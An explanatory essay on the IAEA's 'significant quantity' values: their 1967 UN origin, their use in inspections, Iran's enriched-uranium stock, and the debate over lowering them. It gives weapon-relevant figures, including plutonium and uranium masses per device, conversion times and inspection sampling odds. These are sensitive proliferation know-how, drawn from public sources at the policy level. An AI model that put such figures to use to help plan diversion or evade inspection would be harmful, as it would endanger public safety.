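# The IAEA's significant quantities: a technical threshold left unrevised since the 1970s, and what it suggests for AI compute thresholds

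## What is a significant quantity, and what is it used for?

A significant quantity (SQ) is the unit the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to plan its inspections of civil nuclear plants. It is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, for example 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA took the values from a group of expert advisers in the 1970s and still uses them, although critics have long argued that a competent designer needs much less. This is somewhat relevant to AI because several laws now attach duties to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and those thresholds can also go out of date.

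The IAEA, based in Vienna, was founded in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve military ends. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In *IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA (1983) explained why states had accepted such checks for nuclear material but not for other dangerous substances. Instruments can detect most nuclear material easily and measure it accurately, unlike poison gas or bacteria. Nuclear material was also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries in the early years.

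At first, safeguards covered single plants and shipments; the IAEA's first inspection, in 1962, was of a research reactor in Norway. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, greatly expanded their scope. Every party except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model text for these safeguards agreements, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 says that safeguards aim to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. The paragraph contains no figures, so the agency had to work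 out how much material is significant and how quickly a diversion must be detected.

### The values

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device "cannot be excluded". The glossary has no legal status, so the values below are the agency's working figures, not treaty terms.

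| Material | Class | One SQ |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | Direct-use | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 t of thorium |

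Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the roughly 0.7% found in nature. Irradiation in a reactor turns uranium into plutonium, or thorium into uranium-233. The plutonium in spent reactor fuel counts as direct-use material, even though someone would first have to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Indirect-use material, such as the low-enriched uranium that usually fuels power reactors, needs enrichment or irradiation first.

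The line between the two classes of uranium is sharp. A 125 kg batch of uranium at exactly 20% enrichment contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one SQ. A batch of the same weight at 19.9% is physically almost identical and contains 24.9 kg, but it counts as only a third of an SQ because, below 20%, one SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235.

In the table, the IAEA counts the weight of the whole element for plutonium, but only the weight of the uranium-235 for enriched uranium. So 25 kg of highly enriched uranium is always less than an SQ. One SQ takes about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, 42 kg at 60% and 125 kg at 20%.

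An SQ is an allowance of material for one device, and it includes what a manufacturer would unavoidably lose in conversion and machining. In its definition, the IAEA warns against confusing an SQ with a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of a material that will sustain a chain reaction. A critical mass varies with the material's shape, density and enrichment, and with any surrounding material that reflects neutrons back into it.

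An SQ can coincide with a critical mass. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012), a blog post by three analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites calculations by the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alexander Glaser for uranium inside a beryllium reflector 5 cm thick. At 90% enrichment, the critical mass is 28 kg, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the same amount as an SQ. The analysts call this match a coincidence rather than the source of the IAEA's number. The match does not hold at 20% enrichment, where the critical mass with the same reflector is about 400 kg, more than three times the 125 kg that make up an SQ.

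### From the unit to an inspection

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) describes how the agency combines the SQ with the idea of timely detection to set detection goals, which determine the kind and frequency of inspections. A detection goal specifies an amount (one SQ), a time within which the agency should notice that this amount is missing, and a probability of noticing.

The time depends on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, which the agency calls the conversion time. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, the IAEA estimates seven to ten days. Oxides and other pure compounds take one to three weeks, as do mixtures and scrap, which fall towards the upper end of that range. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium or thorium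 takes three to twelve months.

These estimates assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, tested the processes on dummy components, and built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They leave out the time needed to transport the material and for final assembly. The agency uses the conversion time to set a timeliness goal, the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. The goal is therefore strictest for material that can be made into a weapon most quickly.

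The probability comes in because inspectors do not measure everything. Take a store with 100 sealed cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium (the numbers are invented, the method is standard sampling arithmetic). To remove one SQ a state would have to empty four cans. If inspectors open *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all four empty ones is

(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)(98 − *n*)(97 − *n*) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97).

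If inspectors open 16 cans, they have about a 51% chance of finding at least one that has been emptied. For a 90% chance they need to open 44. The SQ determines how many cans a diverter must empty, so it helps set the inspectors' workload even if nothing has been taken.

The detection goal is general, but the agency also sets an inspection goal for each plant, which has two components. The quantity component covers what inspectors must do to conclude that nobody has diverted one SQ or more over a material balance period (the interval between two full stocktakings), and that nobody has secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the plant. The timeliness component covers the periodic checks they need to conclude that nobody has abruptly diverted one SQ or more during the calendar year.

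Both are needed because a state could divert 8 kg of plutonium all at once or gradually. If it takes the material all at once, an inspection between stocktakings may reveal the loss. If it takes a little under 700 g a month for a year, each loss may look like measurement error, and inspectors have the best chance of detecting it in the material balance for the whole period. Gradual diversion is mostly a concern at bulk-handling facilities, where the material is powder, liquid or gas and inspectors have to measure it. At most reactors, they can count fuel assemblies instead.

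The agency wrote the rules behind these inspection goals between 1988 and 1995, with separate rules for each type of plant. It has since moved towards plans for each state as a whole, which take account of that state's fuel cycle and technical abilities. These plans still use the SQ. Planners analyse the paths by which a state could acquire one SQ of weapon-usable metal, and they can set a target such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a given period.

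### Iran's uranium in significant quantities

The best-known current use of the unit is probably to measure Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The figures below come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (4 June 2026). They are the agency's estimate of the uranium that Iran held as uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began to bomb Iranian nuclear sites. The last two columns are simple arithmetic and give upper limits, because the agency reports each batch as enriched "up to" a given level.

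| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | SQs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 47.8 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301.2 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 36.8 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 264.5 | 10.6 |

The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 264.5 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or 10.6 SQs at 25 kg each. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the material, or 10.4 SQs, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. The stock enriched to up to 5% may hold more uranium-235 than the 60% stock, but it counts for less than half as many SQs because it is indirect-use material. The 20% material shows how awkward the class boundary can be. If it is in fact slightly below 20%, it counts as about 0.5 SQs instead of 1.5.

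Nobody outside Iran can say whether these figures still hold. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency's newest report, of 13 November 2026, finds that Iran has still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the same report as saying that the agency cannot conclude that no material has been diverted. This reflects missing evidence and is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. But the agency's conversion time for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, which include uranium hexafluoride enriched to 60%, is one to three weeks, and the report came about 17 months after the bombing.

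### The "bomb's worth"

Journalists and officials usually convert SQs into numbers of bombs. The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, described the 440.9 kg as "enough, if further enriched, for 10 nuclear weapons", and attributed the calculation to the IAEA. The arithmetic is right, but "if further enriched" is imprecise, because the agency already classes uranium at 60% as direct-use material and the SQ does not assume further enrichment.

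Moore objects more generally to describing the SQ as either the approximate or the minimum amount needed for a weapon. He is right about "minimum", because the definition doesn't rule out a device made with less. His objection to "approximate" is weaker, because the IAEA uses the word itself. Summaries of the definition tend to leave out the phrase "cannot be excluded". The SQ is the amount at which the agency will no longer assume that a bomb is impossible, and a state that holds one SQ may still fail to build a bomb that works.

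A simpler mistake is to divide the total weight of uranium by 25. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues collected two examples in March 2012. *The Economist* had reported that Aviv Kochavi, then Israel's director of military intelligence, thought Iran's 100 kg of uranium at 20% would be enough for up to four weapons if Iran enriched it to 90%. Dividing 100 by 25 gives four, but the material contained only 20 kg of uranium-235, less than one SQ. The magazine did not give his assumptions, and he may have had a smaller bomb in mind. Four weapons would be correct at 5 kg of uranium-235 each, but that estimate would not be based on the IAEA's SQ.

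In the other example, a White House blog post said that the United States had helped to remove more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium from over ten countries, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs". Some of this was Soviet-supplied reactor fuel enriched to much lower levels than weapon material; fuel from one reactor in Ukraine was at 36%. If 36% was typical, the 400 kg contained 144 kg of uranium-235, or fewer than six SQs. Making the same mistake with Iran's 60% stock today, by counting all the uranium instead of only the uranium-235, would give 17.6 SQs instead of 10.6.

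Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues suggest a further correction, which is less well founded. A kilogram of uranium-235 is less useful to a bomb-maker in uranium enriched to 20% than in uranium enriched to 90%, but the SQ does not account for this difference above the 20% line. They therefore use another IAEA unit, the effective kilogram, which for uranium enriched to 1% or more is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Iran's 100 kg at 20% comes to 4 effective kilograms, which they compare with the SQ of 25 kg. But the SQ is measured in kilograms of uranium-235, not effective kilograms. One SQ is 22.5 effective kilograms at 90% enrichment and only 5 at 20%, so the comparison changes the definition of the SQ it is meant to apply. The IAEA uses the effective kilogram for other purposes, such as deciding whether a place that handles nuclear material counts as a "facility".

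Their defence of the SQ is more persuasive. They agree with the American analysts Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine that the values should be lower, at least in some contexts, and they point out that an experienced weapon state needs far less uranium for a bomb than a terrorist group with a crude design. But they would still keep the SQ as a reference point, because states have agreed on it and one can apply it to a stock of uranium without guessing how good the owner's weapon designers are.

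## Where did the 8 kg and 25 kg figures come from?

The IAEA traces both figures to an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects and costs of nuclear weapons. The report took the figures from a Swedish study and used them to estimate what a small nuclear arsenal would cost. In 1977 the IAEA's advisers recommended the same two figures for planning inspections.

### A cost estimate for the United Nations

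In December 1966 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, U Thant, for a report on the effects of using nuclear weapons and on how acquiring them would affect a state's economy and security. He appointed twelve experts, four from nuclear-weapon states and eight from other countries. They delivered a unanimous report on 6 October 1967, about nine months before the NPT opened for signature. The IAEA cites the report by its document number, A/6858, and the UN printed it in 1968 as *Effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons*.

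Both figures appear in the report's part on economics. The experts estimated that one warhead with a yield of about twenty kilotons would need about 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium (90–95% uranium-235) or about 8 kg of plutonium containing 95% plutonium-239. Twenty kilotons equals the explosive energy of 20,000 tons of TNT, and the report said the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were nearly that powerful.

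At the prices the experts assumed, the uranium for one warhead would cost about $300,000. But that price depended on enrichment plants on the American scale, and the three American plants had cost about $2.3 billion to build. The experts therefore expected a country that wanted only a few warheads to choose plutonium, which would cost between $120,000 and $900,000 per kilogram depending on the size of the plant. Their examples included plants that would make 8, 80 or 160 kg a year, enough for one, ten or twenty warheads.

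For this purpose, the exact weight of material in a warhead mattered little. The experts estimated that a force of 100 plutonium warheads, with bombers and missiles to carry them, would cost at least $1,700 million over ten years, including only $151 million for plutonium. If each warhead had needed half as much plutonium, the total cost would have fallen by less than 5%. The experts also warned that some of the information was hard to get and that "no estimates can be better than illustrative".

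An annex to the UN report credits both weights to "a Swedish study made for the purpose of this document", which also supplied the costs of a warhead factory and underground tests. The report does not show how the Swedes calculated the weights or how much they rounded them. Martin Fehrm, who ran Sweden's defence research institute, was one of the twelve experts, but nothing in the report links him to the study. Sweden had no nuclear weapons, and the experts noted that military secrecy severely limited the published information on assembling a warhead. The figures are therefore probably estimates by well-informed people who had never built a bomb.

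### From cost estimate to inspection unit

The IAEA's older safeguards rules contained no explicit technical objective, and inspectors worked out their methods through practice. INFCIRC/153 stated an objective but gave no numbers. The job of supplying them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), technical experts who advise the agency.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the IAEA's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) spent several years working out numerical values for safeguards. The group decided to quantify four things: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm, in which the agency wrongly concludes that a state has broken its agreement. SAGSI sent its estimates to the agency's Director of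 Safeguards in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and judging how well safeguards were working, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

The agency then presented the goals to its Board of Governors in the Safeguards Implementation Report for 1977, document GOV/1911. The IAEA mentions this presentation in its 1983 booklet but does not mention a Board vote to adopt the numbers.

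According to the same booklet, the agency took its "threshold amounts", an older term for the amount of material needed to make one device, from the UN report. The agency then moved from these to SQs, which had to cover the much wider range of materials that inspectors find in civil plants.

| Material | UN report, for one 20-kiloton warhead | Threshold amount | SQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg, with 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg, with more than 95% plutonium-239 | 8 kg of plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238 |
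| Enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium at 90–95% | 25 kg of uranium at more than 90–95% | 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium at 20% or more |
| Uranium-233 | Not costed | 8 kg | 8 kg |

The UN experts' figure was 25 kg of uranium, but the SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90–95% enrichment, the experts' amount contains 22.5–23.8 kg of uranium-235. It takes 26.3–27.8 kg of the same uranium to supply 25 kg of uranium-235, so the SQ is 5–11% larger than the experts' amount. The agency acknowledges that SQs and threshold amounts agree in weight "though not exactly in composition", but it does not explain why it chose uranium-235.

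The plutonium figure was also later applied to more kinds of plutonium than the UN experts had considered. They were estimating the cost of plutonium made for weapons, which a reactor operator gets by removing the fuel early. Fuel in power reactors undergoes roughly ten times as much irradiation, so its plutonium contains more of the isotopes that weapon designers don't want. The SQ is 8 kg for both, a cautious choice because it treats the poorer material as if it were weapons-grade.

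The origins of the other values are less clear. The UN experts left uranium-233 out of their cost estimates because it was still rare, so the agency's 8 kg figure for that isotope probably came from another source.

The IAEA's booklet also does not explain why the SQ for low-enriched and natural uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235. Enriching that amount would yield more than the 25 kg that counts as one SQ of highly enriched uranium. The UN experts put the output of the American plants at 4.5 g of uranium-235 for each kilogram of natural uranium. At that rate, 10 t of natural uranium, which counts as one SQ, would yield 45 kg of uranium-235, or 1.8 SQs of highly enriched uranium. Cochran calculates that one SQ of uranium enriched to just under 20% would yield even more, 79–80 kg of uranium at 93.5%, which is about three SQs.

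The definition became stricter while the numbers stayed the same. A threshold amount is roughly what a single device requires, while an SQ is roughly the amount for which the agency cannot exclude that someone could make a device. One would expect the more cautious definition to have a lower number. The UN figures were also for a twenty-kiloton warhead, but the SQ definition covers a device of any yield, and a less powerful bomb can use less material. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Moore quotes, describes the common understanding of an SQ as the material for "one Nagasaki-like nuclear weapon". That fits the UN calculation better than it fits the IAEA's definition.

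### What the numbers assume

The agency assumed that a government rather than a thief would take the material. In the 1983 booklet, it explained that a national system for protecting material against theft or terrorism might treat a much smaller quantity as significant, for example because plutonium is so toxic. Moore reports that the US Department of Energy counts 4 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, and he attributes the lower figure to the department's assumptions about the adversary.

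The government was also assumed to be making its first bomb. Thomas Shea of the IAEA wrote in 1992 that the values relate to a "first nuclear explosive" built by a state without nuclear weapons (quoted in Cochran and Paine's *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, 1995). Shea was writing 15 years after SAGSI's recommendation, in a paper about safeguards on material from military stocks, but the agency had taken a similar view in 1983. Although one missing SQ would mean almost nothing in a state that already had an arsenal, the agency noted then that it could have serious political and local military consequences in some non-nuclear-weapon states.

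The values also include an allowance for losses in manufacturing. The booklet gives no rate of loss, but if a quarter of the metal ended up as scrap, a state that diverted 8 kg would have 6 kg left for the bomb. It is hard to confirm that the original figures included such an allowance, because the UN experts did not mention losses when they gave the two weights. The Swedish study may have included one, or the agency may have wrongly assumed that the figures did, in which case 8 kg was someone's estimate of the amount in a twenty-kiloton warhead.

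Cochran and Paine object to any allowance for scrap, because a bomb-maker can recover a significant part of it. They are right that scrap can be recovered, but recovery takes time, so it probably helps more with a second bomb than with a first.

The agency's most consequential assumption was that a newcomer would not have the skill to make a bomb with less material. In a footnote to the 1983 booklet, it conceded that "highly sophisticated techniques" available to nuclear-weapon states could significantly reduce both the critical mass and the threshold amount. It called these special cases that it did not need to consider, and it kept the higher figures.

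This was an assumption about what other states knew, and such assumptions can go out of date. The UN experts had already written in 1967 that simple warheads were becoming cheaper to develop as the technology became public knowledge, and that a new country could avoid the pioneers' mistakes. They presumed that it would be hard to shape the conventional explosives that set off a plutonium bomb, but pointed out that various countries already made shaped charges for bazookas and for piercing oil well casings. This suggests that the numbers needed a review from time to time, even if they were right at first, though it doesn't show that a newcomer in 1967 could have built a bomb with much less than 8 kg of plutonium.

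### Provisional numbers without legal force

In 1983 the IAEA wrote that its detection goals, including the SQ, "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that policy had to play a part in choosing them. Physics determines the critical mass of a given lump of plutonium, but the agency had to decide how skilled a designer to assume, how weak a bomb to worry about, and how large a risk of missing a diversion to accept. It said it had set the values provisionally and would use them until it developed new goals that made safeguards more effective and efficient.

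The agency also treated SQs as guidelines when it set goals for particular plants. At a typical research reactor, where one fuel assembly holds no more than 400 g of highly enriched uranium, inspectors counting the fuel aimed to notice a single missing assembly. But at a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium in bulk, measurement errors were so large that the agency set an inspection goal of up to five SQs.

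The SQ values only affect how hard the IAEA looks for diverted material, and therefore how likely it is to notice a diversion. They are not treaty terms, and they do not allow a state to divert smaller amounts. A state that puts 1 kg of safeguarded plutonium into a weapons programme breaks its agreement, just as a state that diverts 8 kg does.

INFCIRC/153 does contain some quantities of its own, which, unlike the significant quantities, become binding when a state signs a safeguards agreement based on it. Paragraph 37 lets a state ask the agency to exempt from safeguards up to 1 kg in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (with enriched uranium counted by a formula), 10 t of natural uranium, 20 t of depleted uranium and 20 t of thorium. The Board can raise these limits for all states, but lowering them would require each state to agree to an amendment.

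The limits for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium are the same as the SQs for those materials, so SAGSI may have taken the SQs from the limits. That might also explain the 75 kg figure, because 10 t of natural uranium contains about 71 kg of uranium-235. But this is a guess based on the matching numbers.

Most people now look up the values in the *Safeguards Glossary*, which has no legal force either. The IAEA states in the foreword to the 2001 edition that the glossary should not be used to settle disputes over definitions when negotiating or interpreting safeguards agreements. The agency published the first edition in 1980 to help outsiders understand its specialised vocabulary. That edition already gave the values for uranium as 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg for low-enriched uranium.

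The agency revised the glossary in 1987 to reflect comments and developments in safeguards. It revised it again in 2001, after a decade of considerably strengthening the inspection system, and most recently in 2022. The definition of an SQ changed slightly. The older wording referred to "any conversion process involved", while the 2001 edition, as Cochran quotes it, has the present wording about losses and critical masses. The values for plutonium, uranium-233 and both classes of uranium are the same in the 2022 edition as in the 1983 booklet.

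The IAEA could probably change the SQs without amending any treaty or safeguards agreement. In 1977 the agency's staff accepted SAGSI's advice, and the Board received the result in a report. A revision could follow the same process. In practice, the staff would need the Board's support, because lower values would mean more inspections, which member states would have to pay for.

The agency has changed the timeliness goals that go with the SQs. SAGSI had advised that the detection time should be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, meaning one to three times as long. In 1983 the agency aimed to detect a diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks. By 2001 the goal for such material, if unirradiated, was one month. The agency also allowed itself more time in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.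 It did not change the SQs, although Cochran and Paine called for an eightfold cut in 1994, and it kept them after later reviews.

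## Are the values too high?

By the IAEA's own definition, 8 kg of plutonium is probably too high, and about 4 kg is the best-supported alternative. The case for lowering it to 1 kg depends on private estimates that outsiders cannot check. Far fewer experts have said publicly what the value for highly enriched uranium should be. The value for low-enriched uranium is the hardest to defend, because a state with an enrichment plant could turn one significant quantity of it into as many as three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

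### The proposal for 1 kg and 3 kg

In August 1994 Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asking him to cut the values for direct-use material eightfold. One SQ would fall from 8 kg to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 kg to 3 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. They did not propose a new value for low-enriched uranium. They published a report supporting the request four days after the letter and revised it in April 1995.

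German authorities had recently seized nuclear material that smugglers had apparently brought out of Russia. According to a *New York Times* article that Cochran and Paine reprinted, one of the deals would eventually have involved 4 kg of plutonium for $250 million. That amount of plutonium is half an SQ at the IAEA's value and four SQs at the proposed one.

Their main historical evidence is the Nagasaki bomb, which reportedly contained 6.1 kg of weapons-grade plutonium, about three-quarters of an SQ. It was the first design the United States tested, so even a country with nobody else's experience to draw on needed less than 8 kg in the bomb itself. In their press release, the two analysts explained the difference as the IAEA's allowance for manufacturing losses, which would then be nearly a quarter of the 8 kg.

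A state might also settle for a weaker bomb than the one dropped on Nagasaki. Cochran and Paine estimate that such a bomb would need 1 to 3 kg of plutonium, depending on the designer's skill, and could still cause severe blast damage across about 40 city blocks. The IAEA's definition sets no minimum yield, so the agency cannot easily dismiss such a bomb as too small.

The agency applies one value to every country without nuclear weapons, whatever its technical level. Cochran and Paine argue that some of these countries, including Japan and Germany, must count as technologically sophisticated, so the value has to be set for a capable bomb-maker. They add that even a less advanced country could find the key technical information in open publications.

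They also argue that an SQ should be "considerably less than the minimum amount needed for a weapon", because a state can take material from more than one place. If a bomb needs 4 kg, a state could take 1 kg from each of four plants, and inspectors at each would be looking for a small loss. This is reasonable, but the 1 kg they propose for plutonium equals their own lowest estimate of what a weapon needs, so it leaves no margin for a second source.

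Cochran and Paine's lowest estimates are also the least certain. They relied on Cochran's own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapons experts who refused to be named. The whole range from 1 to 3 kg comes from their own judgement in sorting bomb-makers into three levels of technical ability. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without secret information, which governments have good reasons not to publish.

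The US Department of Energy, which makes American nuclear weapons, has a more authoritative figure. Cochran and Paine report that by 1994, secrecy rules allowed its experts to acknowledge that someone could make a nuclear weapon with as little as 4 kg of plutonium. The true minimum may be lower, because this figure is only what officials were allowed to disclose, and Cochran and Paine say that modern American weapons contain less. But the US developed those weapons after decades of testing, which a state building its first bomb would not have done.

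The 4 kg refers to plutonium in the weapon. A state that lost the share of material implied by the Nagasaki comparison would have to divert just over 5 kg, while one that recovered its scrap would need little more than 4 kg. Both amounts are well below an SQ.

The IAEA could reply that the department was describing what an experienced weapon state can do, while safeguards are planned around a beginner. But the definition of an SQ does not mention beginners. It is also hard to see how the agency could exclude a device at 6.5 kg when the first bomb tested used 6.1 kg and the American government says 4 kg can be enough.

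### Old techniques, wider knowledge

Cochran and Paine call the IAEA's values "outdated", but the techniques they have in mind for building weapons with less material are much older than the values. They say that American designers knew these techniques by the late 1940s and early 1950s, and that the United States tested devices with very small amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in early 1951, during the Operation Ranger series.

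Those tests took place 16 years before the UN experts published their figures and 26 years before SAGSI recommended them to the IAEA. If this account is correct, the values were already higher than a skilled designer needed when the agency accepted them. The agency knew this in general terms, since it conceded in 1983 that nuclear-weapon states could use less material.

Later, more people had the knowledge. In early 1951 only the United States and the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. By 1994, Cochran and Paine argue, a state without nuclear weapons could draw on 50 years of published information about their design. Public debate had also become easier. *The New York Times* noted that the minimum amounts had long been among the most closely guarded secrets, so a critic in the 1970s would have had no official figure like the Energy Department's 4 kg to cite.

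This distinction affects how the agency should keep its values up to date. A government can usually date its own advances in weapon design, but knowledge spreads gradually, and there is no single event from which the agency could learn that a typical newcomer has become skilled enough to need only 6 kg, or 4 kg.

There is little evidence of how far the knowledge had spread. Cochran and Paine say that the information is available, but they do not identify a country that built its first bomb with 1 to 3 kg of plutonium. Reading about a technique is much easier than making it work, and the laboratory that produced the American devices of 1951 had already conducted several nuclear tests. The *Times* article, though broadly sympathetic to the proposal, also reported that a bomb becomes harder to build as the amount of material falls, and that experts thought only advanced nuclear states had the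 skill and equipment for the smallest ones.

It is fair to call the IAEA's assumption about newcomers outdated, but misleading to say that progress in weapon design made it so. The 1951 tests establish at most what a leading weapons laboratory could do. They give a lower limit for the most capable states but provide little evidence about the average one.

### What weapons experts said in 1994

Reporters asked several people with nuclear weapons experience about the proposal, and Cochran and Paine reprinted the articles. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the American government on nuclear arms, wanted a figure between the old value and the proposed one. He said the SQ for plutonium should come down at least to 4 kg, "and perhaps somewhat less", if it was meant to represent a hazardous amount.

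William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought it probably made sense to lower the current number if that was economically feasible, whether the right one was four kilograms or one or two. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer at Los Alamos, praised the two analysts for performing a "public service" by disclosing the lower numbers, but the article gives no figure from Taylor himself.

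Carson Mark, who had led weapons design work at Los Alamos for two decades, disagreed vehemently. He accepted that sophisticated designers could make a bomb with less material, but he said it was not clear that terrorist groups could. He called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

Mark's objection about terrorists does little to defend 8 kg as the value for safeguards, because the IAEA plans safeguards against diversion by states, which have laboratories, money and years to prepare. He also conceded the main technical point about skilled designers. He was right that a terrorist group that buys a kilogram of stolen plutonium does not yet have a bomb, and the objection was relevant to Cochran and Paine's proposal because they had linked it to smuggling.

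The gap between skilled and unskilled designers is even wider for uranium. Cochran later estimated that the Hiroshima bomb, a much simpler weapon than the Nagasaki bomb, contained about 64 kg of highly enriched uranium, which is more than one SQ. The 25 kg value may therefore be too low for a crude uranium weapon, although it is still too high for a more skilled builder if the American estimates are right.

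None of these experts defended 8 kg as the amount of plutonium that a capable state needs. The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. The disagreement was mostly about how far to lower the figure and whether the change was worth the cost. Hazel O'Leary, the American energy secretary, did not take a side on the number, but she asked her own experts to review the question and said it was important to have the debate.

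This is good evidence for lowering the plutonium value, but weaker evidence for lowering the uranium value. Garwin's and the Energy Department's 4 kg figures were both for plutonium, and Quirk's figures only make sense for plutonium. The main public support for a value of 3 kg of uranium-235 is still Cochran and Paine's own estimate.

Moore describes an "arguable 'hole'" in safeguards if the current values would let a state divert enough material for a weapon without the IAEA detecting it. He refers readers to "IAEA 'significant quantity' values: time for a closer look?", a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the SQs of different materials with each other and with the categories that national regulators use. They concluded that the IAEA may regulate some materials too loosely while requiring disproportionately tight accounting for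 others. On this view, cutting every value equally would be the wrong remedy, because the inconsistencies between materials would remain. They suggested ways to make safeguards more effective at lower cost, and acknowledged that these had drawbacks.

### Why the rules against theft use lower figures

US rules for guarding nuclear material use figures much closer to those Cochran and Paine proposed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, divides special nuclear material (SNM) into three categories. According to the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, the top category, Category I, starts at 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. A company that holds or transports that much must meet the NRC's strictest requirements for guarding the material and accounting for it.

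The rule also covers combinations. The regulator multiplies the weight of plutonium and uranium-233 by 2.5, adds the weight of uranium-235, and applies Category I if the total is at least 5 kg:

uranium-235 + 2.5 × (plutonium + uranium-233) ≥ 5 kg.

A plant with 1 kg of plutonium and 2.5 kg of uranium-235 reaches exactly 5 kg. It would need the strongest protection, although it holds only an eighth of an SQ of plutonium and a tenth of an SQ of highly enriched uranium.

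Similar limits apply to shipments between countries. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material also has a Category I, which the NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* treats as identical to the American one.

The Energy Department has a more detailed system for its own sites, with limits that depend on how easily someone could use the material in a weapon. The table compares the SQs with the department's limits, as Cochran and Paine gave them in 1995, and with Cochran and Paine's own proposal.

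| Material | SQ | Cochran and Paine's proposed SQ | Energy Department's top category: metal and similar pure products | Energy Department's top category: oxides, solutions and other high-grade forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg | 6 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | 1 kg | 2 kg | 6 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg | 20 kg |

The last column weakens the comparison, because much of the plutonium in civil plants is oxide powder or solution, and for those forms the department's limits were only a fifth to a quarter below the SQs. The NRC does not make the same allowance for form, so there is no single American figure.

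The rules also have a different purpose from safeguards. They are meant to prevent theft, and their categories determine which buildings and shipments need the most guards, barriers and alarms. The people who run the plant generally want to prevent theft too, whereas under safeguards the possible diverter is the state that operates or controls the plant.

The limit above which material must be guarded can be well below the amount needed for a bomb. A fence and a guard force protect everything in a store, so a regulator can require them at 2 kg without also requiring a plant to measure its annual flow more precisely. A low limit also makes sense because thieves could combine material from two robberies, and the authorities might never recover it.

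The 2 kg limit makes more sense as a safety margin than as an estimate of what thieves need for a bomb. As an estimate, it would imply that thieves were better designers than the states the IAEA worries about. Mark argued the opposite, and he was probably right. The NRC's definition refers to the risk of a "clandestine fissile explosive", but that doesn't mean the commission thinks a thief could make one with exactly 2 kg.

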